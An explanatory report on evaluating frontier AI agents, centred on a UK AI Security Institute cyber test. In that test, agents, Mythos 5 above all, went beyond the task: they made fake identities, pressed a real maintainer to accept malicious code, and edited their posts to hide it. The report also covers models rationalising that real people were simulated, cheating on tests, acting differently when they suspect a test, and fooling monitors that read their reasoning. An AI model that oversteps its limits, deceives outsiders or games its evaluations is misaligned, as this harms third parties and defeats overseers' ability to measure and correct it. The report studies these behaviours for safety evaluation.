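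Testers also can't ethically ask volunteers to attack a real hospital, so they need safe substitute tasks and evidence that success on them predicts success on the real task. The experiments can take months, while the government and Anthropic had a day. To save time, the researchers suggest using earlier experiments to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new human trials only when the predicted uplift crosses a threshold. For a jailbreak, testers would have to measure those scores with the bypass in use, because the bypass or the remaining safeguards may weaken the model.

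### How companies respond to outside findings

Amazon's report led to a specific fix within three weeks, which is unusual for an outside finding. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, Belfer Center, November 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and independent testers since March 2023. It identifies 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a model change or new safeguard that the company linked to the finding.

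The figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A developer may fix a problem quietly to avoid drawing attention to it, or include the fix in its next model without saying who found the weakness. But outsiders can't verify a fix they don't know about, and a tester who hears nothing can't tell whether to test again. Governments were not much more responsive. Of 211 findings, a broader group that includes less serious ones, 40 had some sign of policy uptake, and binding action followed in only one case.

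Most published evidence about frontier models comes from their developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents companies publish with new models, and found that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received money from the developers whose models they tested.

Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. These steps should bring findings to the company sooner, but Anthropic still decides which reports count as serious. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the June order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models.

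## The British cyber test of July 2026: what agents did beyond their task

In late July 2026, AI agents in a capability test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive and attack people outside the test, although nobody had asked them to. AISI was measuring how well the agents could hack. Unlike in the Amazon research, which set out to get past Fable 5's safeguards, nobody was attacking the models.

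### The test and the people outside it

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models in a comparison of two simulated computer networks. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data, such as a file hidden behind the network's defences. AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents access to the open internet, which a human attacker would also have. Both were common practice in elicitation because they help show the most a model can do.

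On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. They then found ten runs in which agents had acted against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

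In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

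The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the test environment.

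The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. The uncertainty is larger than that because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent.

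### What the usual tests would have recorded

A capability score for this task would show whether the agent found the data or how far it got, but not whom it had deceived on the way. If the malicious code had given Mythos 5 a way into the simulated network, an automatic scorer could have counted the run as a success.

A jailbreak test would also have missed the problem, in this case because AISI's request was legitimate. Even a model that resisted every known jailbreak should have accepted the exercise, and the harm came from how Mythos 5 carried it out. The filters on public models might have blocked some of its actions, but blocking hacking doesn't show how an agent will behave in work it is allowed to do.

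The test accidentally revealed a propensity. The AI Security Institute considers propensities much harder to test than capabilities, because testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity.

### Cheated runs and capability scores

Cheating on a test is a milder form of the same behaviour, in which an agent reaches its goal in a way the testers did not intend. AISI had found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than the other public models it had tested. These invented results for 100 runs of each model show how much the treatment of cheating can matter.

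| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 50 | 58 |
| Successes by cheating | 20 | 2 |
| Failures | 30 | 40 |
| Score if cheating counts as success | 70% | 60% |
| Score if cheated runs are left out | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| Score if cheating counts as failure | 50% | 58% |

Model A leads by ten points if cheating counts as success and trails by eight if it counts as failure. Counting it as failure may understate A's ability, because A might have solved some of those 20 tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs assumes that A would have solved the cheated tasks as often as the others, which is probably too generous, since cheating is most useful when a model is stuck. Testers could close the loophole and repeat those tasks to see how many A solves.

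METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that time horizons are even more sensitive to this choice, because reclassifying a few runs of very long tasks can change the result enormously.

The strict score is the right one for someone who needs honest work. But it doesn't distinguish cheated runs from ordinary failures, so testers should also report the cheating rate, which is 20% for A and 2% for B.

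### Replaying the attack with different facts

To measure a propensity, testers need a setting in which the model behaves as it would in real work, and enough runs to catch rare behaviour. They also need a comparison condition, a second version of the situation that differs in one known respect. Without one, they can count how often a model misbehaves but can't tell why.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built such comparisons for AISI from the most serious run. On long tasks, an agent's software regularly condenses the work so far into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code, changed some facts in it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the replies of websites and programs, so nothing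 reached a real person.

The original summary called real people "personas". The researchers replaced this with neutral wording in every version, then inserted up to 16 clarifications. These stated, for example, that the agent was on the live public internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, or 225 runs per model.

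The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. The researchers also questioned the model separately, using the same edited summaries. With about four clarifications, it already said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. So it could draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but it did not act on that conclusion during the task.

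Adding a section that explicitly told the model not to attack cut attacks to three in 25 runs. This worked far better than giving it facts from which it should have concluded the same thing. Three in 25 is still a high rate under an explicit ban, although with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

A weakness in the replays may have raised the attack rate. The edited summary still listed the attack among the agent's next steps, which contradicted the facts in the summary, and the model may have given too much weight to what looked like its own earlier decision. The researchers also point out that limits on a task usually come from the user or the system's instructions, not from a summary. "Continuing the attack" included preparing for one, so these rates don't measure how often attacks were completed.

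Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of reasons that they judged clearly invalid. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Every invalid reason they saw favored the view that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated more often as its attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs a second model judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real.

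The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. The one-sided errors support the label, but the suspected cause is less certain because AISI had no detailed information about the training.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. This result depends on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction between the models' answers and their actions was clear for just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

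### One hundred other exercises

The replays begin with the attack already under way, so they can't show how often a model would get that far. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named the permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

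| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while the attack rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models. Overall capability does not explain the difference. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored the same on the Epoch index in October, but Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code and GPT-6 Astra tried in almost a third of its runs.

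The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they did not attack. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if an attack were easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of room for text before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

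As with FAR.AI's attacks, a result with no incidents is weaker evidence when the trials resemble one another. GPT-5.5 attempted each of the 100 exercises five times and had no incidents in the 500 runs. This puts its true rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence if all the runs are independent, but only below about 3% if repeated runs of an exercise always turn out the same way. New exercises therefore add more evidence than repeating old ones. The July test had far too few runs to show that a model rarely oversteps. Its five models without incidents averaged about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps in a quarter of its runs would still have a 7.5% chance of completing nine without an incident.

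None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs in July and 60% in the simulated exercises, which all began with failed attempts. Incidents were much rarer in the wider search described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic first found three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, so a low count can partly reflect gaps in the search.

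### When a model suspects a test

A model's suspicions can distort a propensity test in either direction. It may attack more readily than it would in real life if it believes the people and websites around it are fake, or behave better than usual if it believes someone is testing its conduct.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The share was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore overstate what it would do on a real network, but its attacks still broke the limits of its task.

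The concern with the newer Claude models is that they may behave well because they suspect a test. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. Testers would report an attack rate of 2%, but the rate could be 10% in real work that aroused no suspicion.

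Testers could limit their analysis to runs in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test, but a model may suspect one without writing so. It is better to make the setting more realistic. However, the most realistic setting is the real internet, and using it in July put real people at risk.

A model's statement that its surroundings are fake is weak evidence that it would behave well in real ones. In July, Mythos 5 made such claims about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which models said they believed they were in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal work. They recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model claims its surroundings are fake.

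### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By 1 October it was able to resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. In August it had also promised to check that each task can be solved by the intended route, which should remove one of the pressures on the agents in July.

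The network controls are probably the most dependable of these measures, because they work whatever the model believes. A false justification can mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident. Under tighter controls, however, an agent that can't download the tools a real attacker would use may score below its true ability, so AISI has to balance the safety of a test against how much the test can show.

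### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's first response was mostly about testing. In August the company said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it was much more critical of its own model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines what the unsanctioned actions show about the model's alignment. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company judged the behaviour severe because Mythos 5 had used fake identities to submit malicious code.

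Anthropic had already judged Claude's behaviour misaligned in the company's own four incidents, where it was easier to excuse. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to real systems. In the British test, internet access was deliberate, and Mythos 5 itself came up with the claim that its targets were simulated.

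AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the explanation as either improved training or awareness of being tested. AISI's study says only that it can't confidently credit better alignment. That is the right conclusion from its data, because the models that attacked less also suspected more often that they were being tested. Both explanations could be partly true. A test that newer models suspected no more often than Mythos 5 did would help separate them, as would records of real work in which an agent could have overstepped.
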